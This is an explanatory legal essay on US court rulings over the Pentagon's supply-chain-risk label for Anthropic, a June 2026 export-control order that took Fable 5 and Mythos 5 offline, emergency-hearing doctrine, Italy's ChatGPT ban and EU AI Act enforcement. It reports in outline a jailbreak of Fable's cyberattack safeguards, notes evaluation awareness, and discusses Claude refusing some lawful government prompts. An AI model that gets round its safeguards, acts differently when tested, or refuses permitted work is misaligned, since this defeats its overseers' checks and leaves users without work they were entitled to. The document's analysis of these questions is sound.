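A hearing wouldn't have removed every reasonable doubt. Lin accepted that the Pentagon's tests could find a hidden flaw because the government gave her no evidence that they couldn't. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, gives some reason to doubt this, but the problem affects every supplier and wasn't urgent in this case. The Pentagon decides when to install a new version of Claude, so it could have heard from Anthropic first and refused the next version if it wasn't satisfied.

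### Why the California judge ruled for Anthropic

On due process, Lin followed *Hesai*, decided nine days earlier. As in that case, the label came with the loss of the right to compete for government work, so Anthropic was entitled to a prior hearing unless the government could show real urgency. The government argued that Anthropic could ask for reconsideration or sue afterwards, but Lin held that this wasn't enough without a specific reason for skipping the prior hearing. Secrecy couldn't be that reason, because the government had filed its entire record on the court's public docket.

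The phase-out further weakened the case for urgency. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic pointed out that the Pentagon wanted it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. If the military could safely use Claude for that long, it could probably have waited a week for a written reply.

Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. In such a case, the company must first show that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's action. The government must then prove that it would have done the same thing anyway, not just that it could have.

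Government lawyers said the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the term quietly. Lin disagreed, for several reasons:

- The Pentagon had worked under Anthropic's limits for two years without recording any concern about its supply chain.
- The president and Hegseth announced their measures the day after Amodei's public statement, and Hegseth attacked the company's "arrogance" and "rhetoric".
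- Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".
- Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security three days before he called it a danger.

Officials later discussed working with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos, which would be odd if they believed the company was a saboteur.

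Lin found further violations of Section 3252 itself. The statute covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that this meant covert attacks, not an open argument about contract terms. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, whose job was research and engineering, had written it while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. Even if he was sincere, he had an obvious reason to see Anthropic as a threat, because it would not give way in the negotiations.

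Section 3252 also requires that less intrusive measures not be reasonably available. Hegseth had declared that they weren't, but Lin found no sign that anyone had considered them. The most obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude, and Anthropic had offered to help with that.

Invented figures show why that omission matters. Suppose that an unreliable Claude would do $10 billion of harm, and that not buying it would prevent $9.5 billion of that. The label would prevent the other $0.5 billion by also keeping Claude out of contractors' work. If Claude is reliable, the label does $3 billion more damage than not buying. By the earlier formula, the Pentagon should choose the label only if the probability that Claude is unreliable exceeds 3 / (3 + 0.5), or about 86%. If contractors' use were the main danger, and the label prevented $6 billion more harm than not buying, the threshold would fall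 to 33%. The Pentagon argued in court that ordinary purchasing powers wouldn't deal with Anthropic's role as a subcontractor, but Michael hadn't mentioned this in his memo.

The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to ban contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. *supply chain risk*, a collection of posts by Gellis and Masnick on the website Techdirt, reports that she cancelled the Pentagon's measures and issued a permanent injunction. In *Hesai*, the label had stayed in place while the government corrected its procedure, but Lin thought the errors here went beyond procedure. The Pentagon remained free to stop using Claude by lawful means.

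### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon

The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion under the 2018 Act, which defines a supply chain risk more broadly. The Act refers to the risk that "any person", rather than "an adversary", may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" the product to deny or disrupt its use.

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that this definition doesn't require bad intent. According to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis by the technology trade association CCIA, the majority read "manipulate" neutrally, as skilfully operating or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to allow, so it considered what Anthropic does regardless of its reasons.

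Katsas had a much easier question to answer than Lin did. It was enough that Anthropic openly builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once. He didn't have to find that Anthropic might secretly poison a model. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation already under way overseas. The majority concluded that the Pentagon had ample support for doubting that Claude would perform as needed.

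The evidence that refuted Michael's theory doesn't fully refute this one. Claude's training could lead it to refuse a lawful order even if Anthropic can't access the model. Because the model is static, nobody could quickly remove the restriction, which could make matters even worse. The Pentagon's tests should reveal most such refusals in advance, but they can't cover every situation that might arise in a war.

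The court gave the Pentagon more deference because the case involved an assessment of national security. It had also deferred to the Pentagon on 8 April, when it refused to suspend the exclusion while the case was pending. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage the Pentagon's choice of AI suppliers during an active conflict.

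On the First Amendment, Katsas held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation.

He rejected the due process claim because the Pentagon had "promptly notified the company of the exclusion and its supporting rationale" and then given it "a fair opportunity to contest the exclusion". The court thus accepted notice and a hearing that came after the decision. The 2018 Act normally requires both beforehand, but the head of an agency can delay them if an "urgent national security interest" requires immediate action. The agency must then provide them as soon as practicable.

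### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen Henderson thought the majority had misread the 2018 Act. CCIA reports that she concluded from the Act's wording and history that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who use deception to subvert government systems. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly, in a contract. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse wrongly reports in its case summary that she argued Anthropic did fall within the definition.

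Henderson objected that under the majority's definition, a contractor is a risk if it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. A company that sells the Pentagon mapping software for 1,000 users and blocks the 1,001st has "denied" the use of a product by controlling how it works. The majority could reply that the Pentagon must still find the exclusion necessary for national security and rule out milder measures, but those conditions offer little protection if judges defer heavily to the Pentagon on both.

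The dissenting judge had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*). But her dissent dealt only with the meaning of the Act, so no judge on the panel wrote in support of Anthropic's due process claim.

### How much of the conflict is real?

| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
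|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What did the court review? | The president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the label | The Pentagon's exclusion alone |
| Why did the government act? | To punish Anthropic's speech | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| When did Anthropic have to be heard? | Before the decision | Promptly afterwards was enough |
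| Result | Measures cancelled | Exclusion upheld |

The different definitions alone could explain the opposite results. A supplier that openly limits how customers use its product might not be an adversary planning sabotage, but might still be a person who could "manipulate" the product in the majority's neutral sense. If Section 3252 had been the only law available, the Pentagon might have lost in both courts.

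The courts' disagreement is also partly explained by the different scope of the cases. Lin had to consider why the president would bar Claude from agencies with no military role, and why Hegseth would forbid a defence contractor to use Claude for unrelated work. A dispute over one term in Pentagon contracts doesn't explain either. The D.C. Circuit considered a much narrower measure, which is easier to explain by the Pentagon's practical needs.

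But the rulings do conflict on motive. Both concern decisions that Hegseth made on the same day, after the same negotiations. The D.C. Circuit's view has better support than Hegseth's angry post might suggest. He threatened the label on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and explicitly tied it to the contract term. Lin's view also has good support, because Anthropic had publicly criticised the military use of AI since January and Michael cited the company's publicity as part of the risk. Most likely, both motives were present. If so, the result depends on which side has to prove what would have happened without the speech, and Lin put that burden on the government.

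The judges also read the same incidents differently. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a federal health agency, found that Claude refused some of its prompts. Lin noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The evidence before her about the military operation was that an unnamed Anthropic executive had "questioned" Claude's use in a remark to a software vendor. Nobody recorded what the worry was, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic had no objection. The D.C. Circuit treated refusals by Claude and a dispute over an operation as good reasons for doubt. Such incidents are weak evidence that a company would interfere with a war, though an official could reasonably worry about them.

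The courts disagreed most sharply about when the Pentagon had to give Anthropic a hearing. Lin held that following a statute doesn't excuse the government from the Constitution, so a general reference to national security couldn't justify skipping a prior hearing. The D.C. Circuit accepted a prompt hearing afterward, although in *Hesai* it had required a specific reason for delay. The 2018 Act's urgency clause gives the Pentagon a better argument than it had in *Hesai*, but only if the matter really was urgent.

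### The best argument for each side

The Pentagon can say that soldiers need to know in advance whether a tool will work. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, makes this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He agrees that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential AI supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Caution also makes sense because Anthropic can recover from lost sales, whereas a failed operation can kill people. The label was also little surprise to Anthropic, which had argued with the Pentagon for months and had three days' warning.

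Anthropic can accept nearly all of this and still object to the label. The Pentagon could stop buying Claude if it had doubts about it, and no court has said otherwise. Calling an American company a security risk goes much further, and it shows other suppliers what may happen if they refuse the Pentagon's terms. The three days' warning also gave Anthropic no chance to answer the evidence or correct technical mistakes in it, because Hegseth said nothing in the February meeting about Claude being unsafe or open to sabotage.

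The argument over the text of the 2018 Act is close. Congress used "any person" in the Act where the older law said "adversary", which helps the Pentagon. But judges often read a general phrase in light of the specific words before it, and "otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words indicated a different kind of threat.

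Anthropic has the better argument on the hearing. The Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for months, Anthropic couldn't alter it remotely, and a short delay would have let the company correct the main error in Michael's memo. After a hearing, Hegseth might still have excluded Anthropic because of the restrictions it admits to building into Claude, but he would have had to give that reason at the start, and Anthropic could have responded.

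### The appeals

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel, or the full D.C. Circuit, to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports Anthropic's arguments that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice Congress required. Anthropic also says the ruling conflicts with Lin's decision and earlier precedents.

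By 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that it probably would, because the D.C. Circuit has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. That is a small sample, though, and appeal courts reject most requests for a rehearing by the full court.

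In April, the government appealed Lin's temporary injunction from March to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and could reach its own view of the constitutional questions. Both sides asked the Ninth Circuit to put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled, and it was still on hold when Lin issued her August decision. A permanent injunction normally replaces a temporary one, so the government would need to challenge the August decision itself to overturn it.

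While both rulings stand, Anthropic remains excluded under the 2018 Act from Pentagon contracts and from contractors' work for the Pentagon. Other federal agencies can still buy Claude, and defence contractors can use it in work unrelated to the military.

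## When may a regulator shut a model down first and hear the developer later?

The Pentagon could probably have waited a week for Anthropic's reply, but some dangers don't allow even that much delay. For more than a century, the Supreme Court has let officials act first and hold the hearing afterwards in a small class of emergencies. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department acted that quickly against Anthropic, with an order that took two of the company's models offline worldwide.

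### Bad poultry, a racehorse and a bank

The oldest of the leading cases is *North American Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908). Chicago officials demanded that a cold-storage company hand over 47 barrels of poultry to be destroyed, alleging that the meat had gone bad. The Supreme Court held that the city did not have to give the company a hearing first. The owner could sue afterwards, and according to LSU Law's *The Classic Case of Destruction of Bad Food without a Hearing*, the officials' own finding about the meat would not count against the owner in that lawsuit.

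The company reasonably objected that the poultry was in a freezer and would keep for months, so there was plenty of time for a hearing. The Court let lawmakers decide whether a hearing had to come first. A court applying the later *Mathews* factors might not, because locking the freezer would have protected the public just as well as destroying the poultry did.

Congress wrote a more careful emergency power into a 1977 law on surface mining. Federal inspectors could stop work at a mine immediately if it put the public in imminent danger or was about to cause serious environmental harm. The Supreme Court upheld this in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), partly because the law defined the emergency in specific terms and a mine operator who asked for temporary relief would get an answer within five days. The mining companies pointed to orders that inspectors had issued by mistake, but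 the Court replied that any such programme will produce some errors and that these don't make the procedure unconstitutional.

In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the hearing came too late. New York suspended a trainer's licence for 15 days after one of his horses tested positive for a drug. State law presumed that he had either drugged the horse or failed to guard it. The Supreme Court accepted the immediate suspension but found the scheme unconstitutional, because it was "as likely as not" that he would serve all 15 days before the state had to prove anything.

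The US Supreme Court stated the rule most clearly in *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen et al* (1988). A grand jury, a panel that decides whether there is enough evidence for criminal charges, had charged the president of a small Iowa bank with lying to the FDIC, the agency that insures bank deposits. The FDIC suspended him 41 days later without first holding a hearing. The law gave it 30 days from his request to hold one and another 60 to decide. The justices unanimously upheld the procedure.

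Taken together, the cases set three conditions for acting first:

1. There must be a specific danger that calls for prompt action.
2. Officials must have some reliable evidence. In *Mallen* the Court asked for "substantial assurance" that the measure was not baseless.
3. A hearing must follow soon enough to make a difference.

How soon the hearing must follow depends on the harm delay does to the person, the government's reason for the delay, and the chance that the first decision was wrong. In *Mallen*, the Court accepted a delay of up to 90 days because a grand jury independent of the FDIC had already found probable cause. The Court also thought the suspension would add little to the damage the criminal charges had done to the banker's reputation.

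Neither reason would apply if a regulator suspended Larkfield's model over the nine break-ins. Nobody independent has checked the exercises, and customers might first hear of the problem from the suspension. If the suspension lasted two weeks, a hearing in the third week would come too late to help Larkfield, as it would have for the trainer.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5, the public version, has strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations for defensive work.

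Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June its chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, adding that he was worried about other companies' models too. The rest happened on Friday 12 June (Eastern Time):

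- **About 1 p.m.:** Officials phoned Anthropic and told it to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat". This comes from a source at Anthropic, who told Axios, for *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), that the officials gave no further details.
- **Afternoon:** Dario Amodei joined three calls with senior officials. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that he defended the safeguards, asked for more time and information, and did not agree to withdraw the model.
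- **5:21 p.m.:** Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It now needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The rule covered its own foreign employees.
- **About 10 p.m.:** Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it had taken both models offline for everyone.

A White House official told Politico that the administration spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate and imposed the controls only as "a last resort". A person close to Anthropic replied that there was never any begging, only the deadline. The times are consistent with both accounts. More than four hours passed between the first call and the letter, but a company can make little use of that time if it doesn't know exactly what it has to answer.

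The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic refused to fix the flaw. An official quoted in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) blamed the company's "recklessness", while a source close to Anthropic said it had never refused. Nearly all these sources are anonymous, but David Sacks, an adviser to the president, publicly accused Amodei of refusing to fix the flaw.

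### What Anthropic knew of the evidence

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government gave the company "only" verbal evidence and that the letter contained no specifics. Reporters who obtained the letter largely confirmed that it lacked specifics. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. He did mention a risk of military intelligence users in China, Russia or similar countries getting the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), but he gave no facts to support it.

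By that evening Anthropic had read a report that it believed was the basis of the order. It replied that the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable to read a particular piece of software and fix any flaws. The flaws Fable found were minor and already known, and rival models could find them too. Nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of cyberattack abilities.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the report and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents. She got the report from Anthropic, which may have expected her to be sympathetic. A White House official said the administration had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency (NSA) and believed it had "proof". Anthropic could respond to Amazon's report, but not to whatever the NSA had concluded from it.

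Anthropic also could not respond to reasons that nobody had given it. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one anonymous source who said that officials also suspected a China-linked group of using Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this during the talks. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the NSA was pressing for emergency controls even before Fable's release, after Anthropic widened the list of organisations with access to Mythos.

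These other reasons matter because the jailbreak alone can't explain the whole order. The jailbreak bypassed Fable's safeguards, but Mythos had fewer safeguards to begin with, so the jailbreak alone gave officials no obvious reason to cut off the selected organisations that used Mythos. Suspected Chinese access would explain that part of the order much better.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks". S&P Global (2026) reports that when a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. He also said that other agencies had not reviewed the order and didn't need to.

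### How the order ended

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by 14 June, but the talks had stalled by the 16th. On 26 June Lutnick wrote a second letter allowing "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

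The main technical change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but that more harmless coding requests are now blocked too. It also says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did say that about the old safeguards, the case for the order looks weaker. But the claim comes only from Anthropic, and strong safeguards can still have a serious flaw.

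Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to important future models, report serious jailbreaks quickly and set aside computing power for government research. Some of this continued work already under way. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Lutnick cited "significant progress" in the second letter, along with Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on security assessments.

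A precautionary order should end when the danger does. The classifier dealt with the danger, but Anthropic's promises about the next model had no bearing on whether this one was safe. Nobody has shown that Lutnick made those promises a condition of lifting the order, but Anthropic was in a poor position to refuse because it was preparing to go public while its two best products were offline.

Kessler later told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the government's process for reviewing new models. President Trump had created that process on 2 June, and it was supposed to be voluntary. Using one company's shutdown to warn others is closer to deterrence, and so to a penalty, than to quarantine.

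### Is using a model an export?

The order's legal basis was also uncertain. Lutnick relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, under a separate regulation, lets the department tell a company it needs a licence when an export might reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

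The department often uses private letters like this one, mainly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. They take effect at once, and the government doesn't publish them. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) points out that this letter's breadth was unprecedented. A regulation about military intelligence in countries such as Russia doesn't obviously justify cutting off access for, say, an accountant in Canada.

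The harder problem is whether Anthropic was exporting anything. A user types a request and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights or source code. The department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought the existing law didn't cover it.

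The government could reply that someone can partly copy a model through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. It could also reply that an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might itself count as controlled technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds both arguments weak. On the first, the rule about releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States excludes finished software, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. On the second, Lutnick restricted the models as a whole, not particular answers.

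Rozenshtein thought the legal framework at least plausible, but he was writing before the letter became public. After Bloomberg published it, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI called the order's legal footing "very shaky". Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order cancelled. The government lifted the order a week later, so the company had little left to gain from the lawsuit.

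### Did the order meet the conditions?

The government's best argument is the danger posed by a known way around the safeguards of a powerful hacking tool, on a service with hundreds of millions of users. That is much more specific than a general appeal to national security. Officials also said that other companies had raised concerns, so the technique might have spread quickly. Even if each day offline cost Anthropic a great deal, a day of attacks on banks or hospitals could have done far more harm.

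The evidence was reasonable but incomplete. Nobody disputes that the jailbreak existed. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little reason to invent a problem, and the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings. But the NSA's check took less than a day and happened inside the government, whereas in *Mallen* an independent grand jury had already indicted the banker. The two sides disputed how serious the jailbreak was, and Anthropic was unusually well placed to help settle that.

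The order's weakest point was its provision for a later hearing. Anthropic could apply for a licence, but nobody had to hear its objections by a set date, and it had no list of changes that would end the restriction. The 2018 Act also exempts export-control decisions from the general law on judicial review of federal agencies, though a company can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

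On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether Anthropic had received the factual basis for the order and a chance to fix the problem. They also asked what would persuade the department to restore access, and who would decide.

Anthropic got its models back after 18 days, much sooner than the 90 days the Court allowed in *Mallen*. Its staff met officials almost daily at first. But Anthropic was worth $965 billion, and its chief executive could get three cabinet-level calls in an afternoon. If Larkfield's twelve employees received the same letter, they might wait weeks for a reply to their emails. A right to a hearing therefore matters most to developers that lack Anthropic's access to officials.

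### When secrecy is justified

Officials can't publish a working jailbreak, because attackers would use it. But that risk doesn't justify withholding the evidence from the developer, which needs the details to fix the flaw.

Secrecy is easier to justify when the evidence comes from a spy or an intercepted message. But even if officials learned in this way that a Chinese group had access to Mythos, they could have shown the evidence to Anthropic staff with security clearances or named the customer they suspected. According to a source close to Anthropic, officials had asked it weeks earlier to cut off a telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and it quickly did. Anthropic couldn't have tested the intelligence behind that request, but it could comply without shutting down the model for everyone else.

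The need for speed is a stronger reason to act before hearing the developer. If a regulator waits two days for a reply, people can keep using the jailbreak during that time. A narrower order might have helped, such as one requiring Anthropic to send every security-related request to an older model, as Fable already does with the requests it blocks. But many jailbreaks work by making a dangerous request look harmless, so the filter might have missed the dangerous requests. Officials who believed the jailbreak was serious could reasonably have concluded that only a full suspension was safe.

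Based on what is publicly known, suspending Fable for a few days was defensible. The government had much less excuse for giving no written evidence, setting no end date and including Mythos without telling Anthropic why.

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes a statutory agency that could complete an emergency review within 72 hours and then order temporary restrictions. The order would lapse unless the agency published or filed a written finding, backed by independent checks, within 30 days. The June order lasted only 18 days, so the 30-day limit wouldn't have shortened it. The 72-hour review might have, because independent reviewers would have judged by 15 June whether the jailbreak was as serious as officials thought. Rasser argues that such a quick review is feasible because reviewers would check one specific claim against tests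 they had already done, rather than evaluate a model from scratch.

### How regulators ground aircraft

Aviation regulators use emergency powers often enough to have settled procedures. On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The next day, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded about 171 aircraft with the same kind of panel until airlines inspected them. It approved the inspection procedure on 24 January, and the aircraft began to return to service. The grounding lasted about as long as the dispute over Fable, but the airlines knew from the first day that each aircraft could fly again once it passed inspection.

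The FAA can also suspend a pilot's or an airline's certificate immediately. The holder then has 48 hours to ask a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, to review whether there is an emergency. The Board has five days to answer and 60 days to decide the full appeal. Under the same timetable, Anthropic could have challenged the June order by the 14th and had an answer about the emergency by the 19th.

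Aviation also shows the risk of waiting for better evidence. A second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, bringing the deaths from the two crashes to 346. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and Europe did so a day later. The FAA waited another day, until it had data linking the crashes. No third aircraft crashed in the meantime, but investigators later traced both accidents to the same flight-control software, so the regulators that acted on weaker evidence were right to do so.

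AI regulators can copy the deadlines more easily than the inspections, because nobody can show that a model has no jailbreaks left the way a mechanic can check that a bolt is tight. Regulators therefore need to decide in advance how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a suspension. After the June order, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The developers have an obvious conflict of interest in writing the scale, but it would give the two sides something more precise to argue about than whether Anthropic was taking the problem seriously.

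### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy had used an emergency power against an AI product three years earlier. On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. The authority also objected that OpenAI hadn't properly told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for training on it and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT in Italy.

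The urgency was debatable, because OpenAI had already fixed the fault and the other problems the authority cited had existed since ChatGPT became available in November. But the authority published its reasons, and in April it listed the changes that would end the ban. OpenAI made enough of them to bring ChatGPT back on 28 April. The ban also affected only one country, whereas the June 2026 order cut off users everywhere.

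The authority then continued its investigation, and in November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month public information campaign. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. The court ruled only that the Italian authority lacked jurisdiction. It did not examine the alleged breaches, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026). Under EU data protection law, the authority where a company has its main European office normally leads cross-border cases, and OpenAI had set up its main European office in Ireland before the fine.

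Within a month, the emergency order had therefore changed how ChatGPT handled Italians' data, but the fine had no effect. Three years after the ban, the court still had not decided whether OpenAI had broken the rules.

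## What protects a developer under investigation in the European Union?

Article 88 of the AI Act makes the European Commission the only enforcer of the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission investigates, decides whether the developer broke the rules, and sets the fine. A developer therefore can't have the fine annulled on the ground that the wrong authority imposed it, as OpenAI did at the Court of Rome. The developer has to rely instead on the procedure the Commission must follow, and on the courts afterwards.

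Articles 88 to 94 and 101 of the Act set out the main steps. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, gives the details. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation took effect on 10 August, eight days after the Commission's enforcement powers did.

### From a first letter to a court

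Suppose Larkfield sells its model in the EU, and the model is capable enough to count as a systemic risk. A case could start with the engineer's letter, a complaint from a company that builds products on the model (Article 89), or an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts (Article 90).

| Stage | What the Commission needs | What Larkfield can do |
|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | A stated legal basis, purpose and deadline | Answer the facts without admitting a breach |
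| Structured dialogue | Nothing; it is optional | Explain, or offer to fix the problem |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Insufficient information, or a systemic risk to investigate | Object to the experts |
| Requested measures (Article 93) | A reason why they are "necessary and appropriate" | Reply first, unless the matter is urgent, or offer commitments |
| Preliminary findings | Suspicions set out in writing | See the file and reply |
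| Decision and fine (Article 101) | Proof of an intentional or negligent breach | Pay, or go to court |
| Court review | A legal challenge by Larkfield | Ask judges to cancel or reduce the fine |

The stages don't have to come in this order. The Commission can investigate and request measures before it opens formal proceedings, or without ever opening them.

Larkfield can't safely ignore the first letter. Under Article 101, it can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for failing to answer a request. That is also the maximum fine for breaking the safety rules and, according to Prighter's *Chapter 12 (Art. 99 — 101)*, for refusing to open the model for an evaluation.

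In *Orkem* (1989), a competition case, the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission could make a company hand over documents and answer factual questions, but could not make it admit a breach. The same principle should protect AI developers. The Commission could ask Larkfield how many weeks it spent on testing, but could not make it confirm that it knew two weeks was too short.

### Opening the model to outsiders

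In an evaluation, the Commission can ask for the source code, the weights and as much access as Larkfield gives its own staff. It must specify the technical means and the deadline in its decision, and the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation.

The Commission can also make Larkfield switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. This keeps the test questions secret, but without those records Larkfield may not be able to show that the evaluators set up an exercise badly, as it says they did in the case of the nine break-ins. The Commission could reduce the problem by keeping its own complete logs and disclosing the failed runs later.

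Larkfield can object to an expert who lacks independence or competence. When the Commission appoints experts, it must consider their contracts with Larkfield or any other developer over at least the past 12 months. It may look further back, but if it does not, it might miss that an expert worked for a rival until 18 months ago.

The standard for removing an expert is high. The Commission may end an appointment if changed circumstances put the expert's independence in "serious doubt". But a developer that objects must "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. Larkfield would rarely have that kind of proof about someone else's contracts.

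### Agreeing to a fix before seeing the evidence

If the evaluation confirms the break-ins, the Commission can request measures under Article 93. Read literally, that article sets a weaker condition for the more drastic measures. The Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" arising from an evaluation to request safety improvements that reduce a systemic risk, but it only needs to find it "necessary and appropriate" to request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A court would probably correct this by asking whether a milder measure could have dealt with the danger, since EU law requires all such measures to be proportionate.

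Larkfield may prefer to offer binding commitments. The Commission could then close the matter without Larkfield admitting a breach. But Larkfield would have to decide while knowing little about the evidence, because it can't see the Commission's file until it receives preliminary findings. A small company worried about bad publicity might promise six weeks of testing for every future model, even if two weeks had been enough.

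Even after closing a case, the Commission can reopen it if the developer breaks its commitments, if the information behind the decision was misleading, or if the systemic risk changes significantly. The last condition doesn't depend on the developer's honesty. Reopening a case for this reason makes sense as a precaution, since a model can become more dangerous as people find new uses for it, but it would be unfair to fine Larkfield for old conduct because of new risks.

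### Twenty-one days and fifty pages

The Commission must send Larkfield its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply before fining it. The Commission may ignore a reply that arrives late.

A developer's reply to the Commission's findings can't exceed 50 pages, which leaves room for roughly 39,000 English words at the permitted 4,700 characters a page. Annexes that only contain evidence don't count towards the limit if they are proportionate in number and length. A complicated case about model safety might still need more space, and the Commission's findings have no matching limit.

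The 21 days are a more serious problem, because Larkfield also has to read the file in that time. The company receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with other people's secrets blacked out. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the rest of the file in full, and they can't show it to anyone at Larkfield. Even they don't get the Commission's internal documents, and the Commission can withhold other documents in exceptional circumstances.

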